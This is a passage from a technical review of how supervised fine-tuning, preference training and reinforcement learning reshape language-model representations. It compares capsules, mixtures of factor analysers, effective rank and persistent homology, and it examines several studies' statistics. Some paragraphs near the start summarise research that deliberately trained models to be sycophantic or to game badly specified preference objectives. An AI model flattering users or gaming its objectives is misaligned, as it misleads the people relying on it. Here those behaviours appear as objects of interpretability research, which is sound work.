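Other studies suggest that the amount of change matters at least as much as the objective. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that the total change in a model's weights had an average norm of about 7.4 for SFT and 0.03 for reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also found larger changes under SFT. It attributes the loss of earlier skills to this difference and suggests the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates.

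*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a way to separate the two explanations. It measured forgetting against KL divergence, or how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. In a small image-classification task, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, so the divergence predicted forgetting regardless of method. SFT on text from a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused as little forgetting as that model showed. A similar plot of chart overlap against KL divergence would test the claim about rewriting. If SFT and DPO checkpoints fell on one curve, the objective would affect overlap only through how far it moves the outputs.

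Lowering the SFT learning rate is another option, but it might not give a clean comparison. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller learning rates did less damage to general abilities and the model still learned the new task about as well. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting, but SFT then failed to reach the same performance on the new task, even with more training. If that holds for sycophancy, SFT may need larger movements to change the behaviour as much, which would be a real difference between the methods.

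### DPO that does change behaviour

The blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* reports a large effect from DPO. It first used SFT to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic, which raised the model's overall sycophancy rate from 0.256 to 0.467, and then used DPO to lower the rate to 0.268. A linear classifier trained on the sycophantic model's hidden states predicted that model's sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without retraining, the classifier scored 0.677 on the model after DPO and 0.611 on the original model.

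DPO had almost restored the behaviour, but the model's hidden states still resembled those of the sycophantic model somewhat more than the original's did. The model also became sycophantic again after 5 steps of further SFT, while the original needed at least 50. This agrees with the finding that DPO doesn't undo the geometry left by SFT, and weak training isn't a plausible explanation here. But the difference in resemblance, 0.677 against 0.611, is modest and comes from a single model. The model also remained more sycophantic than the original on one type of question (0.447 against 0.393), which could account for part of that difference.

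Preference training can also change representational geometry considerably. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous paper, used badly specified preference objectives to make a Qwen-3 model sycophantic and verbose. It reports a severe loss of dimensions at the MLP down-projection of layer 6, the same kind of component that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

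Wang and colleagues generally write "reward optimisation", and sometimes "RL", but every reward run they report used DPO on a fixed set of responses. On measures of a whole layer's dimension, DPO is closer to SFT than to RLVR. Their runs also used only one base model and one random seed, so they can't establish a rule about reinforcement learning.

Studies of reinforcement learning itself give mixed support. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that SFT made some alignment-related concepts harder to separate inside the model, while RLVR largely preserved their separation. SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model fell between the two, so part of RLVR's advantage may come from keeping outputs close to those of the original model.

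*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) kept one sparse autoencoder (SAE) fixed while the model trained. The variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 52% to 54%, but the set of active latents changed steadily. By the end, its overlap with the original set (latents in both sets divided by latents in either) had fallen to 0.716. This looks like reweighting, in which the model uses existing directions on different occasions, although an SAE that misses over half the variance could also miss new directions.

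*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found much larger movement. It followed a direction related to reasoning and memorisation through training with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. The cosine between the direction before and after training averaged 0.45 across layers (about 63 degrees) and was lowest in the middle of the network, at 0.17. The 63-degree average is larger than the average angle of any chart in the SFT runs. Both kinds of result can be right, because a single direction can turn by 63 degrees inside a subspace that does not move. Wang and colleagues would classify that as a change in readout, and their overlap score would not change.

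## Concepts as regions of activation space

Fine-tuning could change how widely a concept's activations spread without moving their average. Neither a curve through centroids nor a flat chart of a behaviour measures this spread. A capsule measures the region around a concept the researcher has named, while mixtures of factor analysers divide a whole layer into regions without labels.

### Fitting a capsule

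Tang and colleagues start from a set of activations $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ that all show one concept, such as 50 occurrences of words for minutes in different sentences. They measure the angle between an activation and a unit vector $a$ by cosine distance:

$$d_{\cos}(x, a) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot a}{\|x\|}$$

This is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The capsule has an axis $a$, a span $s$ that sets the width of the cone, and a shortest and longest permitted length. All four have simple formulas:

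$$a = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\|x_i\|}{\left\|\sum_i x_i/\|x_i\|\right\|}, \qquad s = \max_i d_{\cos}(x_i, a), \qquad n_{\text{low}} = \min_i \|x_i\|, \qquad n_{\text{high}} = \max_i \|x_i\|$$

For example, three activations in a plane might be $(4, 3)$, $(4, -3)$ and $(2, 0)$. Dividing each by its length gives $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(1, 0)$, which average to $(0.87, 0)$, so the axis is $(1, 0)$. The cosine distances from the axis are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The span is therefore 0.2, which corresponds to a cone that reaches 37 degrees from its axis. The activations' lengths range from 2 to 5.

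Axis drift is the cosine distance between a checkpoint's axis and the base model's. The other measures of change are the differences in span, in the two length limits, and in the gap between those limits. If training rotated all three activations by 30 degrees, the axis drift would be 0.13 and the other measures would be zero. If it moved the outer two activations to $(4.8, 1.4)$ and $(4.8, -1.4)$, the axis would not change and the span would fall from 0.2 to 0.04.

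Two coverage curves show how the activations fill the capsule. The span curve gives the fraction of activations within each cosine distance of the axis, and the norm curve gives the fraction at or below each length. For the concept "stripes" in CLIP, an image model, the span curve rises steeply, stays flat and rises steeply again, which Tang and colleagues interpret as two clusters. But the curve separates clusters only if they lie at different distances from the axis. In the example above, the outer two activations are 74 degrees apart, yet both are at a cosine distance of 0.2 from the axis.

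### Which changes a capsule detects

Most of the changes to the weekday ring considered earlier would not show up in a capsule. Suppose the seven centroids lie on a ring of radius 1 and share an offset of length 3 perpendicular to its plane. The axis then runs along the offset, the span is 0.051 and every centroid has length 3.16. The capsule stays the same if the ring rotates within its plane, the days swap places or the ring moves to another plane perpendicular to the offset. Squashing the ring to half its width changes only the minimum length, which falls to 3.05, because Monday is still as far from the axis as before.

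However, a capsule changes when the whole cloud shifts, whereas measures such as Procrustes distance and CKA remove that shift by centring. Adding the same vector of length 5, in a new direction, to every day's activation would turn the capsule's axis by 59 degrees. Unrelated concepts again serve as a control, since their axes would also turn if the whole layer had shifted.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

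In their language-model experiment, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for formatting. After 750 steps, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 0.512 to 0.536. Even if they used the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the gain would be only about 1.2 standard errors if the two scores were independent, so the model may have learned very little.

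The researchers tracked 18 concepts at five layers. The concepts were groups of words for arithmetic operations, units of measurement and things that recur in the problems, such as people. Most of the concepts barely moved. The average axis drift was below $7 \times 10^{-6}$ at every layer, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.2 degrees. At layer 27, the last layer, only seven of the 18 spans changed by more than 0.005.

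The clear exception was the concept of minutes, whose span at layer 27 fell from 0.711 to 0.594 late in training. Its cone narrowed from 73 to 66 degrees, while the axis barely moved. The spans for months and years shrank much less, and the span for hours hardly changed. Tang and colleagues conclude that RLVR sharpens a few concepts at particular layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

Reinforcement learning on questions about images moved the axes more, but almost entirely in the final layer of Qwen2-VL, where the average drift reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees. The cones kept nearly the same width, but the range of lengths in that layer narrowed within the first 50 steps.

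For comparison, pretraining a CLIP model from scratch rotated the axes at all five layers examined and reduced the average span in the last of these layers from about 0.61 to 0.28.

### What high coverage means

To validate the method, Tang and colleagues fitted about 260,000 capsules across several models, each to 50 samples of a concept, and tested each capsule on 50 new samples. On average, a capsule contained 94.3% of the new samples. Almost any cloud of points would give the same figure, so this result doesn't show that concepts are shaped like capsules.

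If a new sample comes from the same distribution as the 50 used for fitting, each of the 51 is equally likely to be the farthest from the axis. The new one therefore falls outside the cone about once in 51 times. It breaks the minimum length equally often, and the maximum length too. With three limits, the expected coverage is about $1 - 3/51 = 0.941$. The calculation is approximate, because the axis depends on the fitted samples and one sample can break two limits, but it also predicts the coverage of simpler shapes:

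| Shape | Limits | Expected coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone only | 1 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Range of lengths only | 2 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Capsule | 3 | 0.941 | 0.943 |

The predictions also hold for other sample sizes. In a separate test on visual concepts, coverage was 0.878 with 25 samples and 0.971 with 100, compared with predictions of 0.885 and 0.970. Coverage therefore reflects the number of samples and limits, and provides little information about a concept's shape.

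Disentanglement, a more informative measure, is the share of samples inside the capsule that belong to the concept, when the test set contains equal numbers that do and don't. A capsule that contains both kinds equally scores 0.5, and the average was 0.583. Given the coverage, a typical capsule also contains roughly two-thirds of the samples that do not show its concept. For the mathematical concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score was 0.607, and a typical capsule contains about 60% of such samples. Individual words scored higher, at 0.786, but text concepts generally became less separate in later layers, and the result for minutes comes from the last layer.

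The length limits add little to this separation. A cone alone scored 0.578, compared with 0.514 for the range of lengths alone.

### Whether the cone for minutes really narrowed

The span depends only on the sample farthest from the axis. If that sample moved closer, the cone would narrow even if the other 49 stayed where they were. The axis would hardly turn, because each sample contributes only a fiftieth of the average. The axis would also stay in place if all 50 samples moved evenly toward it, so the published figures fit both explanations.

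Tang and colleagues tested how much the extreme samples matter by replacing the maximum with the 95th percentile. Excluding roughly the farthest 5% of samples reduced the average span by 17% to 29%, depending on the type of concept. The span for minutes fell by 16% during training, so two or three samples could easily account for the drop. The researchers kept the maximum because tighter limits exclude many genuine samples of the concept, but a percentile would be safer for tracking changes. Comparing the span curves for minutes before and after training would also show whether the whole curve moved or only its end.

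The choice of concept adds to the uncertainty because the researchers singled out one of 90 spans (18 concepts at five layers), so the bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores applies here too. The tests of sampling stability don't resolve this uncertainty, since they used visual concepts and compared capsules from different samples within one model. Axes fitted to separate sets of 50 differed by 0.014 on average, but there is no equivalent figure for how much a span changes by chance during training.

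Refitting the capsules to the 50 samples reserved for validation would show whether the cone for minutes narrows there too. The researchers could also estimate a chance level by forming many random groups of 50 tokens and recording the largest contraction among 90 spans. Tang and colleagues treat the findings from their training runs as hypotheses that need testing across models and random seeds.

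### Mixtures of factor analysers

A capsule represents a concept as a single region, but a word with two meanings may have two. Tang and colleagues found that they could steer a model's definition of "church" towards either the institution or the building by moving activations between clusters within the concept. Mixtures of factor analysers learn the regions from the activations themselves, and several regions can cover one concept.

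Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model a layer as a collection of $K$ Gaussian clouds. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre. The columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace, which contains the main directions in which activations vary there. The coordinates $z$ are independent and normally distributed, and $\epsilon$ is noise with a diagonal covariance $\Psi$, the same for every region. Region $k$ therefore has covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. The density of the whole layer is

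$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

where the weight $\pi_k$ is the fraction of activations that the region accounts for. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful, not its individual axes.

The model assigns an activation to regions by Bayes' rule. The responsibility of region $k$ is its share of the density at that point:

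$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

A region's responsibility for an activation depends on the region's shape as well as its centre. Suppose an activation is 2 units from the centres of two regions with equal weights. In the direction from its centre to the activation, one region has a standard deviation of 2 and the other has a standard deviation of 1, and they are otherwise alike. The wider region has a responsibility of 0.69.

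To fit the mixture, Shafran and colleagues first ran K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations and used the cluster centres as starting values for $\mu_k$. They started with equal weights and random local directions, then adjusted all the parameters together by gradient descent to maximize the probability of 100 million activations from a large text collection. They trained 12 mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local dimensions per region.

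Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, where the local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad, such as one for film and book genres. Regions in Gemma tended to group activations by word, and those in Llama by topic. Large concepts extend over several regions, much as several SAE latents can each cover part of a curve. In the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% of the sampled regions had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

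### Regions compared with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues split activations into the parts each method uses to rebuild them, and measured what share of the parts' total length was interpretable. The mixtures averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. This comparison favours the mixtures because they have only two parts, a centre and a local offset. The centre is likely to be long because it includes the average of the whole layer, so a sensible label for it can account for most of the score. The criteria also differed. For the local offsets, graduate students compared an activation's neighbours with distant points in the same region, while for SAEs a language model judged whether an existing description of each latent fitted the context.

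According to the paper's text, SAEs have lower reconstruction error than the mixtures in every setting. In its figures, however, the largest mixture has the lower error at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, for example, the mixture's error is 0.004, compared with 0.023 for the SAE.

The mixtures also beat SAEs on all eight tasks in a benchmark that tests whether a method can find and change one piece of information inside a model. In Gemma, the mixtures scored 85.7 and the SAEs 71.7 for a city's continent, and 80.2 and 64.9 for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For these tests, the researchers trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAE scores came from earlier work with large dictionaries. A single region covering all the data matched the mixtures on the questions about cities, so dividing the space did not help there.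 But it scored only 35.0 on the multiple-choice task in Gemma, which is good evidence that local regions matter for some kinds of information.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods independently by drawing points from the shape each one finds for a concept, inserting them into a model and scoring the text it writes. Scores run from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fluent, relevant and varied text. Over six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, the mixtures averaged 1.40 and SAEs 0.99. Flat subspaces fitted directly to examples of the concept did better, at 1.54 to 1.59, and drawing points in all directions around the examples' average gave 1.39. In this model, a region's centre seems to contribute much more to the score than its local subspace.

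For the days of the week, the mixtures beat SAEs in three models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they scored 0.32 and SAEs scored 1.40. Appapogu and colleagues choose one region per concept, so the mixtures may have scored lower because Llama's weekdays are spread over several regions or share one with other words.

### Comparing the regions of two models

No published study appears to have used a mixture of factor analysers to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) comes closest. It compares unlabelled clusters in ten base models and 100 versions fine-tuned on small datasets, finding the clusters by looking for peaks in the density of last-token activations from 9,974 prompts. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of clusters. The paper attributes this to small groups merging into more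 meaningful ones, but the clusters matched the prompts' source datasets less well after fine-tuning. The clustering algorithm first estimates the data's dimension, and that estimate rose in nearly every model, which may itself have affected the number of clusters. The study also doesn't match clusters between models, so it can't identify which regions merged.

A mixture would allow a more detailed comparison, although the following procedures are extensions that researchers have yet to test. The simplest is to fit a mixture to the base model, keep it fixed, and run both models on the same text. Hollowell did something similar with a fixed set of 171 emotion vectors, using them to read base and tuned activations on the same 500 neutral dialogues. For a mixture, the average responsibility of each region shows how often each model uses it. The researcher can also follow individual tokens between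 regions:

$$T_{kl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_k(h_i^{\text{base}})\, R_l(h_i^{\text{ft}})$$

If the entry for $k = 3$ and $l = 8$ is 0.02, then 2% of tokens were in region 3 in the base model and are in region 8 after fine-tuning.

A fixed mixture can't describe regions that only the fine-tuned model uses. Shafran and colleagues warn that it assigns an unfamiliar activation to some region even if none fits. The researcher should therefore compare the density $p(x)$ that the mixture gives the fine-tuned model's activations with the density it gives base activations left out of the fit. A much lower density, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens, would mean that fine-tuning had moved activations outside the regions the mixture describes.

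The researcher could let the regions change by continuing to train the base mixture on the fine-tuned model's activations, with each region keeping its index $k$. The change in $\pi_k$ measures how much more or less the model uses region $k$, the distance between the old and new $\mu_k$ measures how far the region moved, and the projector overlap between its old and new local subspaces measures how far it rotated. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space have an expected overlap of 0.0024.

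If one region held the whole weekday ring, moving the ring to another plane would lower this overlap, but reordering the days within the ring would not change the region's weight, centre or covariance. If each day had its own region, reordering the days would move the tokens for Tuesday to another day's region, and the change would appear in $T$.

Another option is to fit the two mixtures separately and match their regions by optimal transport. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, define a distance for this purpose:

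$$MW_2^2 = \min_{w} \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\left[\|\mu_k - \mu'_l\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(C_k + C'_l - 2\left(C_k^{1/2} C'_l\, C_k^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_{kl}$ is the weight that moves from region $k$ in one model to region $l$ in the other. The weights leaving region $k$ must sum to $\pi_k$, and the weights reaching region $l$ must sum to $\pi'_l$. The first term in the brackets measures how far the centre moves, and the second measures how much the shape changes. If a centre moves by 3 and the standard deviation in one direction grows from 1 to 2, the terms add up to $9 + 1 = 10$. Two mixtures of 8,000 regions each have 64 million pairs, so the researcher would probably have to consider only nearby regions. The formula also assumes that the models share coordinates. *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) offers related distances for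 models that don't.

As with separately trained SAEs, the researcher would also need to fit the regions to the base model a second time as a baseline, because the regions depend on how the fit is initialised. Shafran and colleagues compared three initialisation methods on the same kind of data, and the average distance between the learned centres was 72, 108 or 144, depending on the method.

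## Dimension and topology of a whole layer

A mixture of factor analysers needs no labels, but it divides a layer into thousands of regions that the researcher must then match between models. A simpler approach is to describe the whole cloud of activations, either by how many dimensions it fills or by its gaps and loops. These summaries are easy to compare across checkpoints, but they can change when the model has lost no information and stay the same when a concept has changed completely.

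### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Put the centred activations in the rows of a matrix and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ be its singular values. Each one is proportional to the cloud's standard deviation along one principal direction. Effective rank, or RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

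If the cloud spreads equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $k$. If the spread along those $k$ directions is uneven, the effective rank is lower than $k$. *RankMe* (2022) used effective rank to predict, without labels, how well vision models' representations would work on later tasks.

A circle has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2. Squashing one axis to half its length gives $p = (2/3, 1/3)$ and an effective rank of about 1.89. Some papers instead normalise the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values. The squashed circle then has $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and an effective rank of about 1.65, so values from the two versions aren't comparable. In both versions, the weekday ring keeps an effective rank of 2 if it rotates, moves to another plane or has its days reordered.

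A related measure, alpha-ReQ, is the exponent $\alpha$ in a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. The exponent is easier to compare between models of different widths than effective rank, which can change with width even when $\alpha$ stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, the eigenvalue version of effective rank is about 280 in 2,048 dimensions and about 430 in 4,096. With $\alpha = 2$, it is about 5 in 2,048 dimensions.

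### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied both measures to checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of each passage. They used the eigenvalue version of effective rank.

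During pretraining, effective rank collapsed while the learning rate warmed up, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. During the growth phase, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. During the later fall, accuracy on factual questions rose sharply. Across checkpoints, effective rank had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.89 with accuracy on science questions, so a higher rank did not mean a better model. But accuracy generally rises during training, so any quantity that falls late in training would have a similar correlation.

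The researchers reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were much more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, the representation just expanded and levelled off.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu-3.1-8B, which its developers built from Llama-3.1-8B by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that it rose under DPO because the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for vision models, which train a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also tend to expand representations.

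They connect the fall under RLVR to less varied answers. With 16 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the model solved more problems after RLVR than before, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer. The evidence about SFT is less direct, because the experiment varied the starting model rather than how much SFT expanded the representation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and those with more pretraining did better on text like the fine-tuning data and worse on other text.

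The post-training result comes from a single training chain, in which each method used different data and came at a different stage. RLVR might have a different effect if it came first. *GRRR* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, although it studied weights rather than representations. The rotations from reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal or weakly opposed to those from SFT when reinforcement learning followed SFT, but considerably more similar to them when both methods started from the same base model.

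SFT can also lower effective rank. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety in turn. In one sequence, effective rank fell at every stage, from 0.74 to 0.58 of the layer's width. They measured all the tokens in a fixed set of prompts and answers, whereas Li, Agrawal and colleagues used only final tokens, which may explain the disagreement. The values are surprisingly high, since a power law with $\alpha = 1$ would give a fraction of only 0.14 in 2,048 dimensions.

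It is also unclear how much an arbitrary update would change effective rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the effect of real post-training on weight matrices with that of a random update of the same size. The same control would be useful for activations.

### Where DPO belongs

DPO groups with SFT by effective rank, but Wang and colleagues group it with reward-based methods because DPO barely moved their behaviour charts, while SFT moved them. Both results can hold because effective rank measures how evenly the whole cloud of representations spreads across directions, while chart overlap measures where a few selected directions point.

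Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along the two directions of a behaviour chart and 1 along eight other directions. Its effective rank is 8.7. If training doubles the spread along the other eight, the effective rank rises to 9.8, but the chart's overlap with its old position stays at 1. If training instead rotates the chart by 30 degrees into two new dimensions, the overlap falls to 0.75 and the effective rank stays at 8.7.

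The training also differed. The DPO runs that preserved the chart had barely changed behaviour, while Tülu's DPO stage followed a full round of SFT.

### Compression without lost information

A fall in effective rank may look like a loss of information, but Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, prove that it need not be. Let $x$ be the activations at a layer and $g$ the rest of the network. For any invertible matrix $G$,

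$$g\left(G^{-1}(Gx)\right) = g(x)$$

A network could therefore store $Gx$ instead of $x$, undo the change in the next step and produce exactly the same outputs. A linear classifier could also recover the same information from $Gx$. But the covariance changes from $\Sigma$ to $G\Sigma G^\top$, whose nonzero eigenvalues can take any positive values, though their number stays the same. For example, if one layer halves an axis of the weekday ring and the next doubles it, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.89 and the model's behaviour is unchanged. The normalisation steps in a transformer rule out most exact rescalings of this kind, so a change in rank reflects a change in the trained model, but it doesn't show whether information was lost.

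Li, Zheng and colleagues measure whether a linear classifier can recover a piece of information, whether the model's decisions depend on it, and what share of the variance it accounts for. They call information erased if the classifier can no longer recover it, rerouted if it remains recoverable but decisions no longer depend on it, and rescaled if only its share of the variance falls.

They pretrained four-layer transformers on sequences generated by two hidden variables, then post-trained them on a task whose reward depended on only one. At the same level of reward, the other variable's share of the variance fell to 0.69 of its original value under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and to 0.13 under SFT. After SFT, the part of that variable that helps predict the next token was still 98% as recoverable as before, but the models' decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the variable.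 Under reinforcement learning, this sensitivity did not fall. Across all experiments, the variable's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and in 153 of these the variable was still at least 90% as recoverable as before.

Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning also produced decisions that ignored the second variable. DPO, which also penalises departures from a reference model, gave the same results on these measures as GRPO with a modest KL penalty.

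The researchers also compared three Qwen base models with their post-trained versions, using synthetic sequences as prompts. Effective rank in the later half of the network fell by 12% to 19%. The share of variance that a linear classifier could explain in the hidden state behind each sequence changed by at most 0.05. This is good evidence that that information was not lost when the rank fell, but it doesn't show what happened to information about ordinary text.

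Lower variance can still make information harder to use. When the researchers froze the small transformers and trained a new linear readout for the second variable, training took longer when the variable had kept less variance (rank correlation −0.93). Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern, with a score for learning a new task falling from 71.0 to 60.7 as effective rank fell. But their comparison covers only five successive checkpoints, so both declines may just reflect the amount of earlier fine-tuning.

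### Persistent homology

Effective rank is the same for a ring and a filled disc, since both spread equally along two directions. Persistent homology distinguishes them because it detects gaps and holes in the cloud of points.

The method places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, it draws a line between their centres, and when three points all have lines between them, it fills in the triangle. Each point starts as a separate component. As the balls grow, components merge, and lines may close into loops that triangles later fill. The method records the distance $\varepsilon$ at which each component or loop appears and disappears, and draws a bar from the first distance to the second. The full set of bars is called a barcode. A long bar indicates a feature visible over a wide range of scales, while many short bars are usually noise.

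The seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1 start as seven components. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so at $\varepsilon = 0.87$ all the components merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until $\varepsilon = 1.95$, when a triangle of days covers the centre of the circle. If fine-tuning squashes the circle to half its width, the loop lasts only from $\varepsilon = 0.85$ to $1.22$.

The barcode depends only on the distances between points, so it stays the same if the ring turns, moves to another plane or has its days reordered. Like Gromov-Wasserstein distance, it therefore needs no matched inputs. Researchers can compare two barcodes with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up their bars so that the total change needed to turn one barcode into the other is as small as possible. This total includes shrinking any unpaired bar to nothing.

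### Barcodes during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tracked how barcodes changed during what they call alignment training. This was SFT with low-rank adapters on the preferred answers from a dataset of human judgements, without DPO or reinforcement learning. They trained TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. All were base models except Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned.

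The 1B models trained for 300 steps and the larger ones for 400. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps early in training. At each checkpoint, they recorded the final-token activations at five layers for 250 prompts of each of three kinds. They drew 64 overlapping samples of 160 points from each cloud of activations and summarised each sample's barcode with 41 numbers, such as how many loops it had and how long they lasted. Because the samples overlap, the researchers averaged the summaries instead of treating them as independent evidence.

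Most of the change came early in training. The distance between the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints peaked near step 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi and Mistral, then fell. The researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints to see how much of the change would fall in the first third of training by chance. The real share was significantly higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. Runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same curves in the three models where they were tried.

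The early peak may have little to do with alignment, because the helpful, harmless and mixed runs were statistically indistinguishable during this period, with p-values of 0.92 or more. Any new fine-tuning data might produce the same peak. Fine-tuning on neutral text would test this.

By the end of training, the three kinds of data produced different barcodes, mainly in how long loops lasted. All three moved the barcode summaries in similar directions but by different amounts, and harmless answers generally had the largest effect. The researchers did only one full run for each model and kind of data, so the differences may partly reflect chance variation between runs. The differences were also much weaker when the researchers used the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the final one.

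Persistence entropy measures how equal the bars are in length. For components, it fell during fine-tuning in the three base models and rose in Phi. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this difference to Phi's earlier instruction tuning, but Phi also has a different architecture and training history, and the study included no other instruction-tuned model.

Their control with random data suggests caution about this measure. A featureless Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension had about 238 loops and a component entropy of about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. With 160 points, there are 159 component bars of finite length, and the entropy reaches its maximum of $\ln 159 \approx 5.07$ when all the bars are equally long. Random points in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so their entropy is close to this maximum. Malhotra and colleagues therefore rely on how all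 41 numbers change together, not on any single value.

Three simpler measures also showed the early burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. In Gemma, the centre and variance settled by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. This could be a slower reorganisation that the simpler measures miss, or slight shifts in many short-lived loops, since even random points have hundreds of them.

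Barcodes gave at most a slight early warning of changes in output. In five of nine runs, changes in the barcodes peaked one checkpoint, or five steps, before changes in the models' next-token probabilities. In the other four, both peaked at the same checkpoint.

### Small changes in a large cloud

The main objection to whole-layer measures is that they can miss small but important changes and don't identify what changed. Suppose a layer spreads equally over 1,000 directions and two of them hold the weekday ring. Deleting the ring lowers the effective rank from 1,000 to 998, and reordering the days doesn't change it. Nor can we tell from a drop of 2 that the weekdays were responsible.

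Effective rank and barcodes, like CKA, give more weight to high-variance directions, which may not be the ones that matter. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested this by deleting principal directions from several models and measuring accuracy on four-option science questions. Removing the top ten directions from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy only from 0.970 to 0.966. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155, which is below chance. The information needed for this task was therefore mostly in lower-variance directions.

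Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations can look almost unchanged while a sparse-feature analysis shows much larger differences. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and tool calling. The first three used 2,000 examples each and the last used 50. For every token in a set of held-out examples, Chopra computed the cosine between the activations before and after training. Chopra then passed both activations through an SAE trained on the original model and computed the cosine between the two lists of latent activities. The average cosines at the end of training, using the largest SAE, were:

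| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, but the pattern is the same. Chopra didn't measure effective rank or barcodes, so this illustrates the general problem but doesn't test those measures directly.

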